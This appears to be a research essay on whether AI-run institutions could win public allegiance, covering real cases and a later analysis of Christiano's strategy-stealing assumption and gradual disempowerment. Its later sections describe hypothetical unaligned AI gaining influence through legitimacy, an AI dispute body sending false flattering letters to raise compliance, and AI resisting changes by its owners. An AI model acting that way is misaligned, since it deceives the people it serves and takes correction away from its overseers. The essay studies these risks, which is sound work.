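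This could be a serious obstacle to winning allegiance through performance. A dosing system that is right 95% of the time will probably make at least one mistake in its first 14 decisions. A patient who then goes back to a doctor who is right 80% of the time exchanges a 5% risk of a wrong dose for a 20% risk. The problem grows with the size of the institution. An office that decides 200,000 claims a year with 99% accuracy still gets 2,000 of them wrong, and any one of those errors is enough for a news story.

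Later research suggests that the aversion is less general than it first seemed. König cites several studies in which people trusted AI with technical tasks, sometimes more than they trusted human experts. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much readier to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may help explain why so many people trust chatbots that often get things wrong, since users can ignore a bad suggestion, such as a bad recipe.

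A claimant can't ignore a benefits office the way a user can ignore a chatbot. If people tolerate errors because they have control, an AI-run institution would find it harder to keep their trust than a chatbot does, even if it made fewer mistakes. A right of appeal would give back some of that control, which may partly explain why the British participants in the permit experiment valued appeals so highly.

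Aversion to algorithms may partly be a dislike of losing. In the American field experiment, workers who got the worse job from the algorithm complained that it didn't know them and couldn't predict how they would perform, but workers who got it from a staff member also complained that she didn't know them.

### What would count as evidence of allegiance

None of this research tests whether people shift their allegiance from a human-governed institution to an AI-run one that performs better. The surveys measure opinions of AI in general or of arrangements that respondents have never lived under. The field experiment involved a real decision by an algorithm, but one that was trivial by the standards of government.

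One useful measure is losers' consent, meaning whether people who don't get the outcome they wanted still accept the decision as fair. Fulay (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 people, who all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the policy issues, and some participants explored a display of those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. These participants rated the decisions as more legitimate than the others did, and reported more trust. This is encouraging for AI as an aid to democracy, but the improvement came from understanding other people better rather than from better results, and participants gave up nothing by rating a decision as legitimate.

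A proper test would need people to give something up. Suppose a country randomly divides its 60 benefits districts into three groups. The first group gets fast, accurate AI-run offices, the second keeps its slower human-run offices, and the third gets human-run offices with enough extra staff to match the AI. Every office sometimes overpays a claimant by £400 and asks for the money back. Researchers could record how many people repay before any threat of enforcement.

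If good performance makes people more willing to obey, claimants should repay more readily in both groups with good offices than in the group with slow ones. If they also repay the AI office as readily as the equally good human one, they are no less willing to obey it because it is a machine. If they repay only the good human office more readily than the slow one, good performance builds support for human institutions but not for AI.

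Even a high rate of repayment to the AI-run office might reflect respect for the government that set it up rather than for the office itself. To tell the difference, researchers would have to study a conflict between the two, for instance if a new minister wanted to close the office and go back to human caseworkers. People who merely found the office convenient might grumble and adapt, while those who felt some allegiance to it would sign petitions, turn up at meetings or vote against the minister, including some whose own claims the office had refused.

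The last thing to watch would be how support changed in a bad year, such as one in which a faulty update led to thousands of wrong refusals. If support fell as fast as satisfaction, the office had only had specific support. If many people still thought the office should keep deciding claims while engineers fixed the fault, it would have begun to build diffuse support.

Allegiance to AI could take a long time to develop. West Germans needed about two decades of growth and elections to come to support the Federal Republic, and AI systems good enough to run a benefits office haven't existed for nearly that long. The lack of evidence for allegiance so far is therefore only weak evidence that it won't develop.

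## Institutions where AI already decides or advises

No country has run that experiment on its benefits offices, but several institutions have given AI a public role, and people's responses provide some evidence about use, trust and allegiance. Most of these institutions are hybrids rather than AI-run bodies, because a person still signs the decision.

### Albania's minister for procurement

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI avatar called Diella to his cabinet to oversee public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, Rama said Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The promise was appealing in Albania, where, as Tirana Times notes, several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and the mayor of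 Tirana was in jail on corruption charges.

Rama claimed output legitimacy for Diella before it had produced any results. Diella also has less power than the title of minister suggests. The constitution requires ministers to be citizens, and the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for the avatar. In a speech on the Albanian Government's website, Rama said that a commission would still make the final decision on each tender, using information from Diella, and that anyone could review the process by hand. But he also said that a very high percentage of the work would no longer involve people. If the commission receives a finished evaluation of every bid and has no staff to prepare its own, it may do little more than approve what it receives.

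Even this hybrid was slow to arrive. In October 2026, more than a year after the appointment, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still promising that procurement would start using AI that autumn, as Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported. According to the news site Charter 97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they still called Albania's compliance with EU standards "problematic". The delay makes their claim about Diella hard to believe, and they may have been crediting it with the effects of older reforms. Rama attributes Albania's progress in procurement to years of work by its human-run agencies.

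Diella does have a record from its earlier role as the virtual assistant on the government's online portal. ebizforum's *Diella*, a conference biography, reports 972,000 interactions by September 2025, a large number for a country of about 2.4 million people. However, the government had closed most of its in-person counters in 2022, so someone who needed a birth certificate had few other places to go.

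Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation is still under way and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still damages the argument for an incorruptible minister, because people can bribe the officials who choose Diella's data and write its instructions. A losing bidder who distrusts those officials has no reason to trust Diella's scores, and can't take the tender to another ministry.

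### An arbitrator that both sides choose

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that settles disputes outside the courts, offers a better test because it uses its AI arbitrator only when both sides agree. The AAA introduced the system in November 2025 for construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, such as a subcontractor's claim for an unpaid invoice.

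The AI arbitration system, trained on past construction awards, summarises each side's case and prompts the parties to check its summaries. It then assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The signed award is very hard to overturn, because American courts set awards aside for reasons such as fraud or bias, but not for an ordinary mistake. The human reviewer is therefore the main protection against a bad decision.

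The AAA promotes the process as faster and cheaper than its usual one. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check whether the decisions are as good. Arbitration is mostly private, and a dispute over something like a leaking roof has no established correct answer to compare a decision with.

A subcontractor who takes a $20,000 dispute to the AI arbitrator may trust it to be right, or she may have worked out that a human arbitrator would cost too much of that sum. She also knows that a person will check the award and a court will enforce it. Her choice is therefore evidence of trust in an arrangement that includes the AAA, the reviewer and the courts, rather than in the AI alone.

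The choice could also become less free. If large builders wrote the AI arbitrator into their standard contracts, subcontractors would have to accept it to get work, months before any dispute arose. A rise in the number of cases would then be weak evidence of what subcontractors wanted.

### Chatbots in parliament and the president's office

Members of Sweden's parliament have started using AI without disclosing it. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University built software to detect machine-written passages in parliamentary motions, the proposals that members submit. Their study, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), describes how they created training examples by having language models summarise texts and then write full ones in the role of a member of parliament. Realtid's *Politiker mörkar sin användning av AI*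 (2026) reports the results for Sweden.

| Parliamentary year | Motions written with AI help | Motions with at least one AI-assisted paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The last figure represents about 300 motions, none of which disclosed any use of AI. The researchers found no large differences between parties, or between Sweden and the UK.

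Detectors like this make mistakes. Members submitted most of the 2022–23 motions before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so many of the 1.7% flagged that year are probably false alarms. The rise since then is too large for false alarms to explain. But the software can't distinguish a member who had a chatbot write a whole motion from one who only had it correct the grammar.

A member signs each motion, so the chatbot makes no decisions, and parliament rejects nearly all motions from individual members anyway. The practice may take up other people's time, however. Euronews (2025) reports that in 2024 the Social Democrat Olle Thorell used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers, whose staff had to answer them by a deadline.

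The Chalmers researchers object to the secrecy, not the tool. Voters choose a representative partly for her judgement, and they can't assess it if they don't know which parts of her work she did herself. But disclosing AI use can also draw criticism. When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used chatbots for second opinions, the AI researcher Virginia Dignum replied, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", which PC Gamer used as a headline. Kristersson's press secretary said that he used it as a sounding board and gave it no sensitive information. Evidence that the chatbot gave good advice won't satisfy someone who objects that nobody elected it. The row also gave backbenchers a good reason not to disclose AI use in their own motions.

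South Korea's president was open about using AI, and in October 2026 the Korean journalist Lee Jung-woo wrote about whether a president can consult an "AI oracle". He asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson whether using a chatbot to research a legal question differs in principle from publicly displaying its answer to strengthen a political argument. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this difficult because the sources they cite may not be what produced the answer. Readers can still look the sources up, but that takes time. Bryson seldom uses chatbots in academic work, but when a good answer is hard to find, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries.

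A leader who cites a chatbot's answer is treating it as a theoretical authority, like a doctor's diagnosis, and presumably expects the public to do the same. But the leader can ask the question several ways and show only the answer that helps. The leader still makes the decision, and the chatbot's answer makes it look impartial. If the public accepts the argument for that reason, the AI's reputation has increased the leader's power, even though the AI has no power of its own.

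### Votes for AI candidates

A few campaigns have asked voters to put an AI system in office. The law required a human candidate each time, so a person ran as the candidate and promised to follow the AI or let it shape the policies.

| Election | Candidate | Votes | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama City, Japan, 2018 | "AI mayor" | 4,013 | 9% |
| Mayor of Tama City, 2022 | "AI mayor" | 516 | 1% |
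| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 (primary) | VIC, a chatbot | 327 | 3% |
| UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve | 179 | 0.3% |

Like Tama City's AI mayor, the other systems had no record in office for voters to judge. Some of the few people who voted for one may have meant it as a joke or a protest. In the Cheyenne campaign, VIC ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI said it had acted against the bot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. A mayor who had promised to follow all of VIC's recommendations would have depended on OpenAI for access to them.

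Sweden's AI Party, which registered for the 2026 election, shows how little power an AI candidacy may give the AI. The party's leader is an avatar of Olof Palme, the prime minister assassinated in 1986, and runs on Anthropic's model Claude. In Flamman's *AI-parti ställer upp i valet*, the artists behind the party said that the avatar sets the direction but only the human members have the power to decide. They admitted that the avatar often contradicts itself from one day to the next. One of them wondered what would happen if the party won a seat.

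### Useful platforms that people don't want to be ruled by

Social media is a better example of good performance without acceptance, because billions of people have used its algorithms for years. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that the platforms brought a real improvement by familiar measures, because far more people could publish, organise and reach an audience. Yet the public increasingly asked why a few companies should decide what everyone else sees. Abiri calls this a legitimacy crisis and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face one.

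Some of the companies responded by imitating courts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals about deleted posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make the way a company moderates speech more legitimate, but can't justify the company having that power. The board can rule that Meta was wrong to delete a post, but not that someone else should have made the decision.

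Abiri draws three principles from this experience. Integration means making the rules for an AI system in institutions that people already accept as lawmakers, such as a parliament or a regulator, so that everyone can see who wrote them. Familiarity means presenting those rules and the reasons for them in forms the public already knows and can learn to use. Publishing a thousand pages of technical documents would fail Abiri's test, which is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the system does and predict its decisions well enough to act. Contestation means giving people a credible second look by an impartial reviewer, with a deadline and a remedy that can correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

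The imaginary housing benefits office already has a statute and a judge, so it does well on integration and contestation. It would need to do more on familiarity. A tenant should be able to work out from a short guide that taking in a lodger will cut her payment. If engineers update the model and it begins to give lodgers more weight, the office should announce the change beforehand and explain it.

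Most support for these principles comes from legal and political theory. The main experimental evidence Abiri cites for the effect of legal form comes from China, where Fu, Xu and Zhang found that presenting a policy as lawful made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. These findings suggest that the principles could also help bad institutions seem legitimate. A company could publish a rulebook, appoint a review board and change nothing else, a danger Abiri calls legitimacy-washing.

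The comparison with social media is also weaker evidence than Abiri suggests. The platforms delivered reach and convenience, but critics blamed them for harassment, false news and harm to teenagers, which are failures of results. No one knows how the public would have felt about equally powerful companies whose products did no visible damage.

People didn't leave, and more than three billion still use at least one of Meta's apps every day. But the companies' lack of legitimacy hurt them when governments acted against them. Australia, for example, has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025, and about three-quarters of Australians supported the idea in a 2024 poll. Many of those supporters must use the apps every day themselves, yet they sided with the government. The choice was easy because adults kept their own accounts. Still, this kind of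 conflict can show whether people are loyal to a service or just in the habit of using it, and a decade of heavy use had earned the platforms little loyalty.

### Toronto, exam grades and Dutch benefits

In 2017, Toronto agreed to let Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, plan a district on its waterfront. Sensors would record how people moved and used energy, and AI would help manage things like parking and waste. Residents, academics and activists fought the plan for three years over privacy and the company's power, and Sidewalk Labs dropped it in May 2020.

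Nobody ever lived in the district, so the opposition can't have been a reaction to bad service. People objected to who would be in charge and what the company would do with their data. Those objections may not be the only reason the project ended, though, because the company blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. A better record elsewhere might also have reassured some opponents, since a fear that a company will abuse its power is partly a prediction about results.

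The exam-grading algorithm that England used in 2020 is harder to classify. Covid had forced schools to cancel exams, so teachers estimated each pupil's grades and ranked the pupils in each subject. To stop grades from rising sharply, the regulator's algorithm fitted each school's ranking to its results from earlier years. It lowered almost 40% of the teachers' A-level grades. Pupils protested in the streets, and four days after the results came out, the government went back to the teachers' estimates.

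The algorithm kept national results close to those of the year before, which was the standard its designers cared about most. It served individual pupils much worse. A brilliant pupil was unlikely to get the top grade if nobody at her school had ever got it. Small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which favoured private schools. The pupils' complaint resembles that of a driver fined because owners of similar cars tend to speed. Their objection would have been just as strong if a civil servant had done the same sums by hand.

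The pupils' preference for their teachers' grades doesn't show that they wanted a human to decide, because the teachers were also far more generous than the algorithm. Teachers' estimates raised the share of top A-level grades from about a quarter the year before to nearly 40%. A fairer test would have compared a strict teacher with a generous algorithm. Still, the algorithm had strikingly few defenders, and hardly anyone marched to protect the value of grades, though universities and older applicants had an interest in it.

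In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often over small paperwork mistakes. From 2013, it used a model to pick out risky claims for inspection, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The officials who inspected the claims didn't know why the model had selected a particular claim.

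In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people made many of the worst decisions. They applied a harsh law, demanded repayment and dismissed parents' complaints for years. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that having a human in the process may not protect anyone. It doesn't tell us much about whether the public rejects AI as such. It also shows that politicians take the blame, since a model can't be held politically responsible. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to first place in the general election. Dutch voters could be appalled by what the state had done and still trust the same political system and prime minister to govern.

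### What the cases show about allegiance

Albanians use their government's portal because they need documents, and people use social media because their friends are there. Usage figures would look the same whether users felt loyal, indifferent or trapped. The American Arbitration Association's cases are more informative about trust because a builder can refuse the AI arbitrator and pay for a human one.

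In none of these cases did people give something up to protect an AI decision-maker from a human rival. This is limited evidence against authority earned by performance, because Diella had barely begun its job, the AI candidates had no record, and the exam algorithm ran only once. Scandals also attract more attention from journalists and scholars than systems that work well, so few outsiders would hear about an AI that had earned acceptance by being right year after year. Banks' software, for example, has blocked suspicious card payments for years, and most customers never think about who decided.

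The first persuasive evidence that people respect an AI's judgement could come from a routine field like construction arbitration. A subcontractor who wins before the AI arbitrator and chooses it again has learned that it suits her. If she instead loses $20,000, thinks the award was fair and agrees to use the AI for her next dispute, that is closer to respect for its judgement, especially if a human arbitrator would have cost her no more.

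## How influence could move without any change in resources

People can give an institution their allegiance without handing over any money or property. Allegiance may therefore be an exception to a well-known argument in AI safety, which implies that people will keep most of the influence over the future as long as they keep most of the world's resources. If a few subcontractors came to respect an AI arbitrator's judgement, it would matter little to anyone else. It would matter far more if millions of people felt the same way about an AI-run court or tax office, particularly if the AI's goals conflicted with theirs.

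### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (not the philosopher Thomas Christiano). He imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control the other 99%, and asks whether people could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving purposes they like.

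His hope rests on a symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, none of the 100 competitors has an advantage, and each should expect an equal share of influence, which would give the human groups 99% in total.

This works only if a human group can match whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. If the AI gets rich by trading shares, a human group with its own aligned AI can make the same trades and keep the profits.

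Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. An AI that wants only paperclips can start building paperclip factories today. People don't yet know what they will want in the far future, so they need influence they can save, such as money. The assumption implies that keeping their options open won't put them at a serious disadvantage.

Paul Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build smart AI without learning to align it, and so have no AI to make the trades for them. Another is that people care about things other than the distant future. If they spent only a tenth of their resources on influencing it while an AI with 1% of all resources spent everything, the AI could gain about 10% of the influence. He still thinks the assumption is close enough to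 the truth to act on. He adds that people wouldn't have to rely on copying, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

### Why legitimacy is hard to copy

None of the eleven failures is specifically about legitimacy, but one of his other examples comes close. In a parliament with obscure rules, one party may know a procedural trick that helps only its own bills. The other parties can't copy the trick, so he thinks they need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament. Whether they have that option depends on the public. If most people regard the existing parliament as the rightful lawmaker, a rival assembly could debate bills but not make law, even with the same budget and fairer rules.

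Money can buy much of what makes an institution useful, but it can't directly buy people's belief that the institution has a right to decide. A group that wants to run its own small claims court can hire good judges, answer the phone promptly and advertise widely. It can even pay people to accept the court's rulings, but a defendant who accepts one ruling for £500 will probably want another £500 next time. At best, the group can pay for years of good service and hope that the belief follows. In West Germany, that belief took about two decades to develop, and the new state had free elections to help it. A rival that starts ten years later with the same money may be behind for a long time.

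If legitimacy counts as a resource, the assumption would still hold, but it would be much less useful. In the comments on Paul Christiano's post, Wei Dai counted reputations among the resources that an AI might gather. If legitimacy counts too, then a change of allegiance is a change in resources. But nobody could then tell from a list of who owns the world's land, money and computers whether people still had their 99%.

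Parliaments and courts now have a good deal of legitimacy, while AI systems have almost none. An AI that owned 1% of the world's wealth couldn't use it to buy 1% of the public's allegiance. People therefore have more influence over AI than their resources alone would give them. The concern is that they could lose this advantage if AI systems governed well for long enough.

### The argument in five premises

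1. AI-run bodies get better results than the human-governed bodies beside them.
2. People notice the better results and credit the AI-run bodies with them.
3. The credit grows into allegiance.
4. Allegiance makes a body's decisions cheaper to enforce and harder to reverse.
5. Human groups can't buy or copy this allegiance.
6. So influence moves to AI-run bodies, even if everyone's share of resources stays the same.

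An AI can gain influence by doing its job well, without deceiving or threatening anyone. For example, people might welcome an AI that pays their benefits on time, even if they would fight one that tried to take power by force.

An argument with this many steps can look more convincing than it is. If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. But some influence would still move, though less, if the premises were only partly true, with AI-run bodies doing better in some fields and winning the allegiance of some people.

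### Two dispute bodies with the same budget

A simple calculation shows how much difference allegiance could make. A city has two bodies that settle disputes over rent, repairs and unpaid bills, one run by people and the other by AI, each with £1.2 million a year. Each body spends £100 to decide a dispute, plus £1,000 on court orders and bailiffs if the loser refuses to comply. The only other difference is that 70% of losers comply voluntarily with the human-run body and 90% with the AI-run one. The figures are invented, because nobody has measured voluntary compliance with a real AI-run body.

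The number of decisions that a body can make effective is its budget divided by the average cost per decision:

decisions = budget ÷ (cost of deciding + share who refuse × cost of enforcing)

| | Human-governed body | AI-run body |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £1,200,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Losers who refuse to comply | 30% | 10% |
| Average cost per decision | £100 + 0.3 × £1,000 = £400 | £100 + 0.1 × £1,000 = £200 |
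| Effective decisions a year | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The AI-run body settles twice as many disputes with the same money. Its view of a reasonable repair or a fair notice period will shape what landlords and tenants across the city expect, including many who never bring a case. The human-governed body would gain more from having losers accept its decisions than from making those decisions cheaper. Even if deciding disputes cost it nothing, it would settle only 4,000 if 30% of losers still refused to accept the outcome.

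The example also shows a gap in the fifth premise. The human-governed body could match its rival by spending £2.4 million, so money can buy the effect of allegiance even if it can't buy allegiance. The price depends mostly on the cost of enforcement, so allegiance is worth most when enforcement is expensive, and AI may make it much cheaper. If AI cut the cost from £1,000 per refusal to £50, the human-governed body would settle about 10,400 disputes and the AI-run one about 11,400, an advantage of only 10%.

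A high rate of compliance doesn't prove allegiance either. People who lose their cases might comply with the AI-run body because its rulings are more accurate or its letters explain them better. The city might also find the body hard to close because replacing it would cost twice as much. This dependence would give the body some protection even if nobody in the city felt loyal to it.

### Whether AI gets better results

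The first premise needs evidence of how well AI performs when people rely on it. Schools and universities provide some of the best evidence, because researchers can randomly assign students an AI tutor and then test what they have learned. The trials published in 2026 had conflicting results.

The result most favourable to AI comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which gave 2,383 students practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos and 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor. The researchers considered the 0.6-point gap small enough to call AI and human tutors equivalent. They could show equivalence for the mathematical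 part of the exam but not for the verbal part alone. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at about 1/918 of the cost per point gained. These results support the claim that AI is as good and far cheaper, which differs slightly from the first premise.

An hour-long experiment also doesn't show how hard it is to get students to use the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some year groups used Khan Academy's online maths exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while others had their usual remedial lessons. The AI group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Khan Academy's exercises seem to produce similar gains without the AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough*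 (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform. Nearly half of the young pupils left to use it on their own never did, although their schools had set aside time for it.

A university trial found that offering students an AI tutor lowered their grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer the tutor in autumn 2025. Compared with other sections of the same course, sections with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also took much less part in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. They may have been asking it for answers instead of doing the work. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model. A newer one might have done better, but a better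 model could also make it easier to avoid working.

Two other trials had good results in ordinary classes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 among 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone who used Google's AI tutor in maths lessons for eight weeks. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its plans in advance. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, notes that teachers designed the lessons and led the discussions, and that pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

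The trials differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion about what makes a tutor work. The instructors in Liu and colleagues' trial also had some control over their tool, since they chose its course materials. But in the two clear successes in ordinary classes, teachers designed or led the work, and a school run that way is governed by humans who use AI. None of these trials tested a school in which AI made all the decisions.

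AI's advantage may also be smallest in the matters that give a government most of its power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. In government, it is easy to check whether a benefits office added up a claimant's income correctly, but not whether its rules are fair to carers.

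If this gap lasts, AI-run bodies will earn credit first for calculations, forecasts and routine claims, which give them little say over a society's direction. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI to keep improving quickly, so the gap may not last. People might also extend their trust from one kind of task to the other. A city whose AI system has forecast floods perfectly for years may let it decide which districts to rebuild, although its record gives residents very little evidence that it will choose fairly.

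### From good results to allegiance

The second premise requires people to notice good results and credit the right party. Salvadorans noticed safer streets at once, but a patient can't see a hospital's survival rate by visiting it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars although they are safer than human drivers. One likely reason is that individual crashes get news coverage, while the low accident rate shows up only in statistics. Credit can also go to someone other than the AI. Edi Rama was claiming credit for a corruption-free Albania before Diella had judged any tenders.

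People may also give an AI system more credit than it deserves. Reading praise of AI swayed online workers in the American field experiment, but having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, adds that people may seldom hear about failures. Using data from many countries between 2016 and 2024, Niu found that publicly recorded AI failures were rarer where governments were more capable and more digital, after allowing for the growth of AI. Niu suggests that efficient offices absorb their mistakes before outsiders hear of them, but a count of public incidents can't rule out that these offices make fewer mistakes. Through praise or unreported failures, AI-run bodies could gain credit without better results, so the argument's conclusion could hold even if its first premise were false.

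The third premise has the least evidence. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 survey, most people who thought AI could decide better than their representatives still preferred some other arrangement for their community. Social media companies gained hardly any loyalty from a decade of daily use. A generation of good service might still earn loyalty, but nothing so far suggests that this happens quickly or by default.

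Even strong allegiance might not give an AI flexible influence. Patients who follow a doctor's orders about their health don't let her choose their mortgage. If people obey an AI-run dispute body about repairs and rent but would dismiss its advice on foreign policy, its influence is real but narrow, and an AI with other goals couldn't do much with it. That influence would become flexible only if people began to obey the AI in new fields because it had done well in the old ones, or if they let it take on one new job after another until its narrow powers added up to a broad one.

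### Whether people could copy it after all

In reply to the fifth premise, Paul Christiano would naturally say that people can set up AI-run bodies too. If an unaligned AI wins support by settling disputes quickly and accurately, a human group with an aligned AI can settle them just as quickly and accurately. Existing human-governed institutions could also adopt AI. The public would then have no reason to prefer the unaligned system, and might prefer one that answers to an elected council.

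This is a good reply if the alternative arrives in time. A city can let its residents choose between dispute bodies, but it will probably have only one tax office, and the first system to run it could keep that role for decades. The public would also have trouble telling an aligned AI from an unaligned one that was biding its time, because both would have the same excellent record. People would then give their allegiance to whichever system started first or had better publicity.

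An unaligned AI could also use methods that decent people wouldn't want to copy. Suppose that after every case the AI-run dispute body writes to the loser that she nearly won and that the fair-minded part of her had always seen the other side's point. Losers like the letters and comply more readily, though most of the letters are false. An honest rival could only match this by lying too. Paul Christiano notes that an agent without scruples about how it gains resources could pull ahead. If people's scruples are strong, he writes, the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

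But allegiance could stop the majority from agreeing. Suppose a government discovers the letters and wants to close the body. People own 99% of the world's resources and could easily close it if they acted together, but they won't if half of them think the body has a right to decide and the government is meddling. Nobody has lost any money or property, yet the majority that was supposed to stop a dangerous minority no longer exists. This is probably the most serious way allegiance could undermine his argument.

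In the comments on his post, he raised a related worry. He was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time", and wrote that this probably belonged on his list of failures. A pension fund might, for example, hand its investments to an AI system with an excellent record. Resources would then change hands, and anyone watching the accounts could see it. A change of allegiance could come first and be much harder to see. Someone who has trusted an AI-run court for twenty years may readily trust a similar system with her savings.

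### Whose influence it would be

Even if people felt allegiance to an AI-run body, the AI itself might not gain influence. A company that owned the dispute body could change its instructions, so any influence the body had would belong largely to the company. That might concentrate power dangerously, but the power would still pass from some people to others. If parliament had set up the body and could still change how it worked, the influence would belong to the public. The AI would have influence of its own only if it could resist changes its owner or parliament wanted, or if so many people took its side that nobody dared to make those changes.

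A second objection is that an aligned AI would hand the influence back. If the dispute body wanted what residents wanted, it would let them withdraw their allegiance once they had decided what to do with it. The argument would then apply to unaligned AI, or to AI aligned with only a few people, but not to AI-run institutions in general.

Wei Dai gives a reason to doubt that this would be so simple. Paul Christiano had written that if a user expected rivals to gather more useful resources, an aligned AI would do better by copying them. Wei Dai replied that competing with an unaligned AI is like playing chess against a superhuman opponent. You may see that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let your own AI choose all your moves. People who want to keep up with an unaligned AI may therefore have to give their own AI more and more discretion,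 including over when it is safe to hand power back. The exchange did not settle the matter. People also may not want the influence back. If an aligned system offered to return the courts to human judges after thirty years of good decisions, the public might prefer that it carry on.

The third objection is that people can withdraw allegiance. If an AI-run body without police or propaganda began to pursue its own goals at residents' expense, they would presumably notice and turn against it. This is reassuring as long as residents can find out what the body is doing and it still needs their cooperation. If everyone who lost a dispute refused to comply, the dispute body's cost per decision would rise from £200 to £1,100, and it could settle only about 1,100 disputes a year. If enforcement cost £50 instead of £1,000, it could settle 8,000 despite the refusals.

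### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end governments' need for their citizens' cooperation. People could then lose influence over the state without transferring their allegiance to anything else.

In their account, two things keep states roughly in line with what people want: deliberate control, mainly through elections, and the state's dependence on people for labour, taxes and soldiers. This dependence gives even dictators a reason to keep their subjects fairly healthy, educated and content. It is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

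AI could reduce citizens' influence over their government in several ways. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on the profits from AI would supply most of the government's revenue, and the government would lose little when its citizens were ill or badly educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public because they don't rely on its taxes. If machines replaced police and soldiers, there would be no people in those jobs to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. And if AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, people might need an AI system to find out what the law required of them.

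Suppose a bookkeeper earns £30,000 a year. An AI system takes over her job, and the government taxes the AI company's profits and pays her £30,000 a year instead. Her income hasn't changed, but she has much less influence. She used to be able to strike, and the government would have lost money if she emigrated. Now it would save £30,000 a year if she left, and it can threaten to cut her payments. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar point to warn that protecting people from economic loss through state payments can make them more dependent on the state. Strictly speaking, resources have moved in this example, since the company and the government now control wealth that her work used to produce.

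The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in the 1960s, though it was already a well-established one and still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it is weaker evidence about a state that could do without its citizens' taxes, labour and soldiers all at once.

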